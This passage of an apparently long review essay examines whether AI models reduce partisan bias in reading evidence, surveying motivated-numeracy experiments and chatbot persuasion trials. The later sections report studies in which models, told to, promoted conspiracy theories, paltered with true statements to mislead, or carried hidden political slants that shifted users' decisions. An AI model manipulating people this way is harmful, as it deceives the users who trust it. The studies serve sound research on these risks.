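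This result fits neither thesis well. The identity-protective thesis predicts that numeracy enlarges the bias, but it did not. The science comprehension thesis predicts that numeracy shrinks the bias, but across the five issues it did not do that either. Numeracy made both sides more accurate and left the gap between them about the same. If an assistant had the same effect, Democrats and Republicans would make fewer mistakes about the gun table but would still disagree about it nearly as often.

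### When a null result means little

Some of the other failures are weak evidence for reasons besides sample size. The experiment only works if participants read the table and some of them can interpret it correctly. The skin cream versions test this, because numerate people should do clearly better than less numerate people on both.

Yu and Opfer did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Their participants, recruited on the online labour market Mechanical Turk, were right 49.9% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Highly numerate participants did much better on one skin cream table and worse on the other, although the two tables differ only in their headings. Conservatives also did worse than liberals on one of the skin cream tables. The study may therefore have found no link between numeracy and bias because none exists, or because many participants clicked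 through without working anything out. Yu and Opfer's follow-up analysis shifted the odds only slightly, by a factor of 1.66, in favour of motivated numeracy.

Connor and colleagues had similar trouble. Their participants were right 43% of the time, with little difference between people with below-average numeracy (40%) and above-average numeracy (46%). Since numeracy barely affected accuracy, it had little chance of affecting bias. The study also ran out of money after 746 of a planned 1,600 participants. Everyone had to research the topic online for ten minutes before seeing the table, and there was no comparison group that skipped this.

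Problems can also be too easy. Ballarini and Sloman discarded three of their nine problems because students answered them correctly at least 91% of the time, which left almost no room for bias to cause errors. The case against motivated numeracy therefore rests mainly on the two large preregistered studies, by Stagnaro and colleagues and by Persson and colleagues, rather than on the many smaller studies that failed to find the effect.

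### Loyalty or prior belief

Even a successful replication would not explain why numerate people are more biased. In a 2021 critique of research linking cognitive sophistication to political bias, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that the usual experiments cannot distinguish party loyalty from prior belief. Most Democrats already think gun bans cut crime. If they read a table more accurately when it supports that view, they may be protecting their place in the party, or they may simply find the answer plausible. Stagnaro and colleagues summarize the point by saying that people who reason more may be relying on their existing beliefs about a topic rather than deferring to their party.

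Careful people recheck their arithmetic when a result surprises them and move on when it doesn't. Each decision is reasonable, but together they catch only the mistakes that favour the other side. The effect would be stronger in numerate people, because they are more likely to find the mistake when they recheck. The 2013 experiment hints at this, since people with average political views also did much better when the right answer was the one they probably expected. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) offers a philosophical reconstruction of the mechanism Kahan describes and raises a related doubt about whether motivation plays any part in it.

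A defender of the original account can reply that participants only had to say what the table showed, and a prior belief about gun bans doesn't affect whether 75% is less than 84%.

Yu and Opfer tried to separate the two explanations by asking people, before they saw the table, what effect they expected the gun ban or the cream to have. People's politics only weakly predicted their opinions about guns in this sample (a correlation of 0.24). When the researchers measured bias relative to these prior opinions, more numerate people showed more of it, even about skin cream, where no party loyalty is at stake. This evidence for the prior-belief explanation has a serious weakness, however. People who saw data agreeing with their opinion of the cream were right 37% of the time, and people who saw data contradicting it were right 61% of the time, which is the opposite of what bias toward prior opinions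 would produce. The analysis also ignored whether the correct answer was "increase" or "decrease", which had a large effect on accuracy by itself.

Stagnaro and colleagues also asked about prior beliefs. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their beliefs, and a further 8 points when it matched their politics. Neither effect varied with numeracy. Some of the 8 points may reflect prior beliefs that the survey question missed, but party seems to have a separate effect.

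The cause of the bias matters for designing an assistant. If people are biased mostly because they don't check answers they expect, an assistant that checks every answer would remove much of the bias without changing what people want. If they are protecting their standing with friends, they have a reason to ignore the checks.

### Other kinds of reasoning skill

Besides numeracy, psychologists measure reasoning with the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you pass the runner in second place, what place are you in? The tempting answer is first, but the right answer is second. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023) tested whether people who score well on such questions are more inclined to believe statements that suit their party. It estimated a 92% probability that they are, short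 of the 95% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

*Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024) examined how well people spot fallacies. People who reasoned more analytically and scientifically were better at rejecting bad arguments on both sides, and their advantage was greatest with bad arguments for their own position. This is the opposite of what motivated numeracy predicts. The paper's explanation is that anyone can find fault with an argument they dislike, so reasoning skill matters most when people like the argument.

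The evidence on political knowledge is less encouraging. According to the review *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025), research still finds that politically sophisticated people are especially prone to motivated reasoning and end up with more polarized attitudes and more misperceptions. A plausible reason is that political knowledge gives people more material for defending a position, whereas knowing how to compare two proportions does not. An assistant can work out that 75% is less than 84%, but it can also give a Democrat the argument that cities may have passed their bans because crime was already rising.

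## Whether help with the analysis reduces bias

In the numeracy experiments, participants had to work out the proportions themselves, and many did not. An AI assistant can do that for them. The closest tests of whether such help reduces bias mostly did not involve AI. Psychologists made the same kind of table easier to read and checked whether people on opposite sides then interpreted it the same way.

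### Printing the percentages

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, ran two such experiments with non-Muslim UK residents, on a topic that divides Europeans more than handguns do. Participants read about an invented study of German towns, some of which had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen:

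| | Towns where support rose | Towns where support fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed rules | 181 | 61 |
| Unchanged rules | 87 | 17 |

The towns that relaxed the rules did better, since support rose in 75% of them (181 of 242), compared with 84% of the others (87 of 104). At a glance, though, the relaxed rules look harmful. As in the original handgun experiment, some participants saw the headings swapped, and others saw the same numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial.

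Gustafsson and colleagues measured people's right-wing authoritarianism with a 15-question scale covering authoritarianism, conservatism and traditionalism. They expected high scorers to welcome evidence that prayer rooms contribute to extremism and low scorers to welcome evidence that they don't. Everyone solved the problem once from the raw counts and then again with help. In Experiment 1 (974 people), the help was a text that explained the calculation, including the 75% and the 84%. In Experiment 2 (1,004 people), the table showed the percentages next to the counts instead. Participants did not learn which answer was right in either experiment.

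Each cell below gives the share of participants who read the prayer room table correctly, first when the answer suited their views and then when it went against them. The article reports Experiment 1's first-round figures and its averages over both rounds, which together give the second-round figures.

| | Without help | Gap | With help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, high scorers | 53.7% / 30.6% | 23 | 56.1% / 47.2% | 9 |
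| Experiment 1, low scorers | 70.5% / 52.3% | 18 | 75.0% / 61.4% | 14 |
| Experiment 2, high scorers | 64.1% / 31.1% | 33 | 64.1% / 62.2% | 2 |
| Experiment 2, low scorers | 65.8% / 46.9% | 19 | 86.8% / 73.5% | 13 |

The gap fell most strikingly among the high scorers in Experiment 2, from 33 points to 2. Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that printing the percentages reduced bias substantially and that explaining the calculation reduced it only slightly. The change in bias in Experiment 1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.525).

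The contrast between the two experiments is less certain than it sounds. Averaged over high and low scorers, the gap fell from 21 points to 11 in Experiment 1 and from 26 to 8 in Experiment 2, but each percentage in the table is based on only 36 to 49 people. The drop from 33 points to 2 depends on 45 people, of whom 14 were right the first time and 28 the second. Among high scorers with a congenial answer, 64% were right both before and after the percentages appeared, so more than a third still got it wrong even though the percentages nearly gave them the answer.

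The samples are small because the analysis kept only people well above or below the average on the scale. In Experiment 2, these were 317 of the 1,004 participants, and about half of them saw the skin cream version. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about moderates, though Gustafsson and colleagues found much the same pattern when they divided people by party, by left and right, or by their view of Islam.

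A bigger problem with the design is that everyone got help on the second attempt, so there was no comparison group to show how answers would have changed without it. Practice could have made the help look more effective than it was, while a wish to look consistent could have led people to repeat their first answer, hiding some of the effect. Participants also only had to say what the table showed, not whether they now believed it.

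### Easier numbers and clearer pictures

Baker and colleagues had already tried another kind of help, which was to simplify the problems. They gave 1,202 Americans six problems each, on subjects such as gun control, climate change and health insurance, in an easy, an intermediate or a difficult version. The easy versions had rounder numbers and printed the totals. People made fewer mistakes on the easy versions, but they were still more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, by about as much as on the difficult ones.

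*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment on how people interpret forecast ranges. One forecast was that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Participants chose the curve that best described which numbers in that range were likely. People who favoured guns tended to choose curves that put more weight on the high numbers, while those less keen on guns tended to favour the low ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences in numeracy and reasoning ability. When a graphic showed that the middle values were the most likely, the bias shrank considerably but did not vanish.

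Yu and Opfer's gun ban study also tested a chart. Half of the participants first saw the numbers as two horizontal bars of equal length, one for cities with a ban and one for cities without. Green marked the share of cities where crime fell and red the share where it rose, so a reader only had to see which bar had more green. The bars were read correctly by 56% of people, against 43% for the table. (The abstract calls this 75% greater accuracy, but that figure refers to the odds of a correct answer.) Contrary to Yu and Opfer's prediction, the bars did not help most on the political problems. They improved accuracy on both topics, and the researchers found no sign that bias had shrunk.

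### The effort account

Gustafsson and colleagues explain these mixed results as a trade-off between accuracy and effort, an idea they trace to Kunda. Reading a table properly takes time, and being wrong about an invented table in an online survey has no consequences, so people skip the work and answer from what they already believe. If the right answer is obvious, reading it takes no more effort than guessing, and prior beliefs have less influence.

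One account of these results is that bias falls as readers have less of the analysis left to do. To interpret the table correctly, they have to realise that the problem calls for proportions, calculate them for each row, and compare them. Baker and colleagues made the arithmetic easier but left all three steps to the reader. The explanation in Experiment 1 did the first two, but only for people who read it through, and Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many didn't. The percentages in Experiment 2 left only the comparison. Dieckmann and colleagues' graphic came close to showing the answer.

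In Experiment 1, the more numerate participants answered correctly 89% of the time when the question was about skin cream but 68% of the time when it was about prayer rooms. They could evidently do the arithmetic, but they seem to have had an easier way to answer when the topic was political.

Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that, through an oversight, anyone who looked only at the top row of their problems got the right answer. Even lazy readers should have done well, but partisans still made more mistakes when the answer conflicted with their politics. They also spent about a minute on each problem, which suggests they weren't guessing instantly. Yu and Opfer's bars removed as much work as the printed percentages did but left the bias unchanged. That result is weak, though, because their participants did little better than chance overall.

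*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that help with the analysis reduces bias. In three studies with 2,799 people reading data on gun control, those who put in more effort were more accurate but no less biased. People were right more often when the correct answer suited their views, but not because they had found the valid statistical argument for it. McKenna and Dunning call this "expressive rationalization", in which people adopt any convenient reason, valid or not, that supports the conclusion they want. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

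The training result is less of a problem for the effort account than it first appears, because training, like the explanation in Experiment 1, teaches a method and leaves the reader to do the analysis. The finding about effort is harder to reconcile with the account. If bias came from not trying, people who tried harder should have shown less of it, but they did not. The effort account may identify the kind of help that reduces bias but give the wrong reason for it.

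A chatbot that explains at length how to compare proportions gives the kind of help in Experiment 1, while one that opens with "support rose in 75% of these towns and 84% of those" is closer to Experiment 2. A typical assistant would also state the conclusion, a step that neither experiment included. This saves readers from comparing the percentages themselves, but gives those who dislike the conclusion something to argue with.

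### Assistants as a source of political facts

Trials of real assistants have mostly measured whether people learn facts, rather than whether they become less biased. Around one in eight British voters used chatbots for political information before the 2024 general election, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body whose staff then ran a set of trials. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports these trials, which recruited 2,858 UK residents in total.

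In the first trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or with an ordinary search engine, and rated the statements again. Research made people believe the true statements a little more and the false ones a little less, and the effect was about the same with either tool. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

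The estimated difference between chatbots and search was close to zero, but given the margin of error, the two could differ by up to half of the average benefit. In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to push a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed what people learned, compared with an ordinary GPT-4o.

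The trials are much less informative about partisans, and they don't show whether Labour and Conservative voters ended up closer together. After researching a topic, people agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by a similar amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This is an average shift, which doesn't measure the gap between parties. The trials also measured "extremism change" by counting people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from just below the midpoint to just above it would count but a move from 6 to 7 would not.

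The shift toward progressive views could have come from the facts or from the way the tools present them. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes research in which accurate chatbot answers to neutral questions about history still influenced people's opinions, so an answer's accuracy doesn't rule out an effect from its presentation.

American results on learning are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety, in which people used ChatGPT, Google Search or nothing. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and felt confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ much from Google users on either measure. Taylor and Richey also report that people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood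 their topic better than those who used Google. Crime and vaccines both divide the American parties, so they suit the question here, but the reported findings are about learning in general.

Averages can also hide groups moving apart. The "Gender Gaps" in the title of Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* are gaps in political knowledge between men and women. A tool that can widen one gap between groups of voters won't necessarily narrow another.

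### BallotBot

The most realistic trial took place during an election campaign. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that used a small OpenAI model and answered only from California's official voter guide. In October 2024, they assigned 1,463 Californians to use either BallotBot or the guide to answer questions about one of three ballot measures, which covered the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes.

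BallotBot did not change accuracy on questions answered in the guide's first page or two. On questions that required reading further, guide users answered 76% correctly, and BallotBot raised this by 14 points. It also reduced how often people were highly certain of a wrong answer, from 25% to 11%. Overconfidence matters for political bias because people who are sure they have read the evidence correctly have little reason to check it again.

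A week later, without either tool, the two groups did equally well on a new quiz. This is less surprising given that people had pasted the survey question into BallotBot in about a third of the 6,805 exchanges. BallotBot was a good way to look things up, but people don't usually remember what they look up.

Ash and colleagues detected no effect on how people voted, but their study could have missed one large enough to decide a close referendum. The share voting yes was 1 point higher in the BallotBot group on the minimum wage measure and about 9 points higher on each of the other two, with margins of error of 11 to 13 points.

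The main analysis uses party only as a control variable, and the sample was 54% Democratic and 17% Republican. An appendix reports what may be the trial's most interesting result about partisans. Participants could return to their tool during the following week. Republicans made up 18% of the people who never returned to BallotBot and 4% of those who did. Among people given the voter guide, Republicans made up 18% of those who never returned and 17% of those who did. So Republicans were about as willing as others to reopen the official guide but hardly ever reopened the chatbot, although both contained the same information.

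The 4% is only a handful of people, and the trial wasn't set up to compare parties, so the result could be a fluke. If it isn't, it is a serious problem for the prediction that assistants narrow divides, because an assistant can't bring two parties toward the same evidence if one of them stops using it.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given partisans an AI assistant and a politically loaded table and then measured whether their readings converged. Several come close:

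- *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) had people check headlines with a chatbot designed to share their politics or oppose them.
- University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with an ordinary ChatGPT or a deliberately slanted one, and members of both parties leaned toward the slant.
- DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive if a short message had first told them it was biased against their party.
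- *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reran the psychology experiments with language models as the participants, which shows how models reason but not what they do for people.
- *Factual Knowledge Can Reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025) used learning modules on gun control, and its title is encouraging about what facts can do, but a module is not an assistant that answers whatever a person asks.

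The missing trial would not be hard to design. It would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, record their party and what they already believe about each policy, and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Alone | The table with raw counts |
| Percentages | The table with percentages printed in it |
| Set question | An assistant's reply to a neutral question that the researchers wrote |
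| Own question | The same assistant, to use however they like |

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether an assistant adds anything to the arithmetic. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much of the benefit disappears when people choose their own wording, which is a separate and probably large problem.

The main obstacle to testing this is the sample size required. If an assistant halved the 9.3-point bias that Stagnaro and colleagues measured, the change would be 4.65 points. When each person reads one table and about half of all answers are correct, the accuracy gap between congenial and uncongenial tables has a standard error of roughly 1/√n in a group of n people. The difference between two groups' gaps has a standard error of roughly √(2/n). An 80% chance of detecting the change requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors, so n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.0465)², or about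 7,250 people per group. If everyone read six tables, half of them congenial, each group would need about 1,200 people, and somewhat more in practice because some people are more biased than others. By comparison, the prayer room results in Gustafsson and colleagues' second experiment came from 171 people.

The trial should measure whether participants think the policy works, as well as whether they read the table correctly. Anyone can paste the question into the assistant and copy the answer, as many BallotBot users did, so almost any competent assistant would appear to reduce bias if the trial measured only readings. If bias comes mostly from avoiding effort, the parties' beliefs should move closer along with their readings. If people are protecting their standing with their own side, they may concede that the table shows 75% against 84% and still believe what they did before. Giving participants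 a second table a week later, without the assistant, would show whether they had learned to compare proportions or had only relied on the assistant.

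## What happens when an assistant argues for one side

Most assistants in the previous trials had instructions to inform people, or no special instructions. In a much larger group of trials, researchers tell a model which side to argue for and measure how far people's views shift. These trials are the best test so far of Kunda's claim that people give up a conclusion they like when the case against it becomes strong enough. Their implications for polarization are less clear, because nearly all of them measure how far one group shifts, not the distance between two groups.

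### How a persuasion trial works

The largest set of trials comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Their procedure is typical:

1. Each person reads a statement of political opinion and rates their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. The survey software randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that has none.
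3. The model receives instructions that the person can't see. These name the position to argue for and usually a strategy, such as telling stories or presenting facts.
4. The person and the model talk for two to ten turns.
5. The person rates the same statement again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at this point.
6. Some people answer again a month later.

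The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and the average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers keep the transcripts, so they can also check whether the model's statements were true.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs and election denial

This line of research grew quickly after *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Conspiracy beliefs were thought to resist evidence, but the researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief fell by about 20%, so a person who was 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure, and the effect lasted at least two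 months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading.

The journal Science has since attached an expression of concern to the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The reduction is still about 20% and lasts two months.

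Other trials have extended the method. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and according to its abstract, the effect survived most of the changes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, when there was little settled evidence to cite. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tested it on beliefs tied to religious and ethnic identity. According to Rand, one of the researchers, the conversations substantially reduced belief among 1,224 people who endorsed such a theory, and people who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably.

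The effects are much smaller for election denial, which is closer to party identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, in *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presential election. In their second experiment, a conversation that answered each person's own claims lowered the belief that fraud had changed the result by about 5 points out of 100, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. Average belief was still about 64 afterward. The strongest deniers changed their views the most. In the first experiment, the tailored facts did not reduce affective polarization, measured by how people felt about the two parties.

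In the second experiment, some people talked to a model that told them they were wrong but was instructed not to use facts or reasoning. In the preregistered sample, belief that fraud had decided the election fell 3.3 points in this group, compared with 2.8 points among people given tailored facts. Only the facts reduced people's confidence in the specific claim they had written down. Some of the shift in the general belief may therefore come from deference to the model, or to what people thought the researchers wanted, rather than from the facts.

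Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether rebutting election rumours before voters read them would reduce belief in them. In the two weeks before the 2024 election, 5,432 registered voters either read an AI-written article or discussed a topic with a chatbot. The content either rebutted claims about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, or covered neutral topics such as planning how to vote. Everyone then read real articles making the false claims. Both formats reduced belief in the rumours by similar amounts, and the effect was still visible the week after the election. Only a tenth of participants were given the AI-written article, so the trial could have missed a small difference between the formats.

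### Persuading people into conspiracies

The same method also works in reverse. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly told the model to argue for it or against it. When they fact-checked the theories, 91% were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

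| Version of GPT-4o | People | Belief after it argued against | Belief after it argued for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at correcting one, and removing the safeguards made almost no difference. People also thought the model arguing for the theory gave them more new information and was less adversarial than the one arguing against it. But arguing against a theory produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims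 left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

Instructing the model to be accurate cut its power to mislead by about two thirds but barely affected its power to correct. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, and often argued against the theory instead. But even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief in it, by about 11 points without the instruction and 5 with it. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Williams made the same point about newspapers, which can serve their readers' prejudices without printing anything untrue.

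A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared newer models from four companies. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A company's design decisions can therefore determine whether its model will mislead people on request.

### Candidates, policies and expert persuaders

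Lin and colleagues ran the best-known test on an election, published in *Nature*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes how the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar trials during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people moved about 10 points.

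The comparison with ads is rough, because the ad figures come from other experiments with other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared ads and conversations directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their two experiments tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate for college, a 30- to 60-second video with a human advocate raised support by about 14 percentage points, and a conversation with a model raised it by 20. Conversations in which the models argued against a higher minimum wage moved people by 14 points. A technical fault blanked out the video for that issue, so Chen and colleagues estimated the ad's effect at about 6 points by adjusting a result from their earlier study.

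Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 the least, but every model beat the ads. However, the models had more time than the ads and wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, several times as many as an ad can fit in. The experiment shows that several minutes of argument with a model persuade people more than one minute of advertising, with both effects measured immediately afterward.

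A tougher test compares AI with humans persuading in the same format. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with random online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the human experts.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Of their eight strategies, telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms was less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Personalization added less than half a point on average, even when the model knew a person's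 initial rating and their reasons for it.

Extra training increased persuasion more than personalization did. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the one with the highest score was sent. This raised the effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a leading commercial model at the time.

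The changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a model with every persuasive advantage they tested would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

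When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehoods do not necessarily persuade better than facts. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. This fits the finding that GPT-4o could correct conspiracy theories just as well when it had to be accurate. But errors could still favour one side. Lin and colleagues told their models to be truthful, yet a commentary on the study, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warns of models "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

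The advantage of including many facts may also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction and found no overall benefit. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20 points to 11. In their transcripts, citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, and people moved less when the model openly rebutted them. These are only correlations, and a model may argue harder with people who are not changing their minds.

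Researchers also disagree about whether conversation itself matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message. Linegar and colleagues found that an article worked about as well against rumours as their chatbot. A likely reason for the difference is that a long conversation contains far more information than 200 words, whereas Linegar and colleagues gave both groups the same content.

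### Slant that nobody announces

In most of these trials, people can tell that the model is trying to persuade them. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the University of Washington experiment mentioned earlier, tested a model with a hidden slant. In it, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats used GPT-3.5, which had secret instructions to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally. Participants first used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine.

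Participants then played a city mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and asked the model for feedback. Democrats who used the conservative model took 5.7 percentage points from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who used the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education. The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a fairer society.

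About 54% of people with a slanted model noticed the slant, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. With fewer than 200 people in the slanted groups, the study could have missed some protection from noticing the slant. It also provides little evidence about deep convictions, since few people hold a partisan position on covenant marriage. But it shows how an assistant could shift opinion on a new issue before the parties have told their supporters what to think.

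### What this says about motivated reasoning

Partisans do not reject all evidence against their views, since likely Trump voters moved toward Harris and Republicans who believed in election fraud became less sure of it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four experiments and did not find that political identification made people easier to persuade. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, and people who used it often were harder to persuade.

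This supports Kunda's account of how people justify a preferred conclusion. A believer who relies on one favourite piece of evidence loses much of their justification when a model explains what is wrong with that evidence. Human opponents could do the same, but few know every theory in detail and stay polite through a nine-minute conversation.

These results don't show that the participants reasoned without bias. A Republican who moves 5 points on election fraud might have moved 15 if the same evidence had concerned an election in another country. The trials didn't measure bias, because they didn't compare people's shifts with those of someone who had no stake in the answer, as the Bayesian tests described earlier do. General conspiracy beliefs fell by 20%, while beliefs about election fraud shifted by a few points. The difference is consistent with identity making people change their beliefs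 less, but the samples and questions also differed.

People also moved about as far toward false theories as away from them, so their willingness to update doesn't mean they will learn the truth. In these experiments, they seemed to respond to what looked like evidence, which they couldn't check during the conversation.

### Why persuasion is not convergence

Whoever writes the assistant's instructions decides which way people move. Suppose again that party A averages 30 on a 100-point policy scale and party B averages 70, and that a model moves people 10 points when it argues against their side but only 4 when it argues for it, because people already on that side have less room to move. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the larger shifts among people who disagreed with the position the model argued for.

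| What the model argues | Party A | Party B | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| For the policy, to everyone | 40 | 74 | 34 |
| Against each person's side | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| For each person's side | 26 | 74 | 48 |

The model is persuasive in every row but the first, yet the gap halves in some rows and grows in others. In the second row, it narrows because everyone moves toward the position of whoever wrote the instructions, and that position may be wrong. The 3.9-point shift that Lin and colleagues found fits this row. If Harris supporters had used the same pro-Harris chatbot, the gap would have narrowed by 3.9 points minus whatever distance they moved in the same direction.

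Chen and colleagues' second experiment is a real example of the third row, because the model always argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26 points among people who had opposed a policy and reduced it by 12 among people who had favoured it. Measured against the control group, the distance between the two camps shrank by about 38 points. Few people would choose an assistant that always disagreed with them, though, and the trial doesn't show how long the change lasted. (Trials of bots that steer people toward moderate positions are a different design, which the next section covers.)

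Fisher and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one in the fourth row. Compared with a neutral model, a liberal model made Democrats less favourable to the conservative topics, and a conservative model made Republicans less favourable to the liberal topics. An assistant that agreed with its users could therefore push the parties apart even on subjects they had barely heard of.

### When users think the assistant is on the other side

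People also have to trust the model enough to listen. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this with 2,144 people who each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. Before a three-round conversation in which GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view, some participants saw a warning that its training data leaned toward the other party. A stronger version added accurate details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

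Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (margin of error 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34% abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22% with the stronger one. A general notice that AI systems can be biased, which didn't name a party, reduced persuasion less than either warning.

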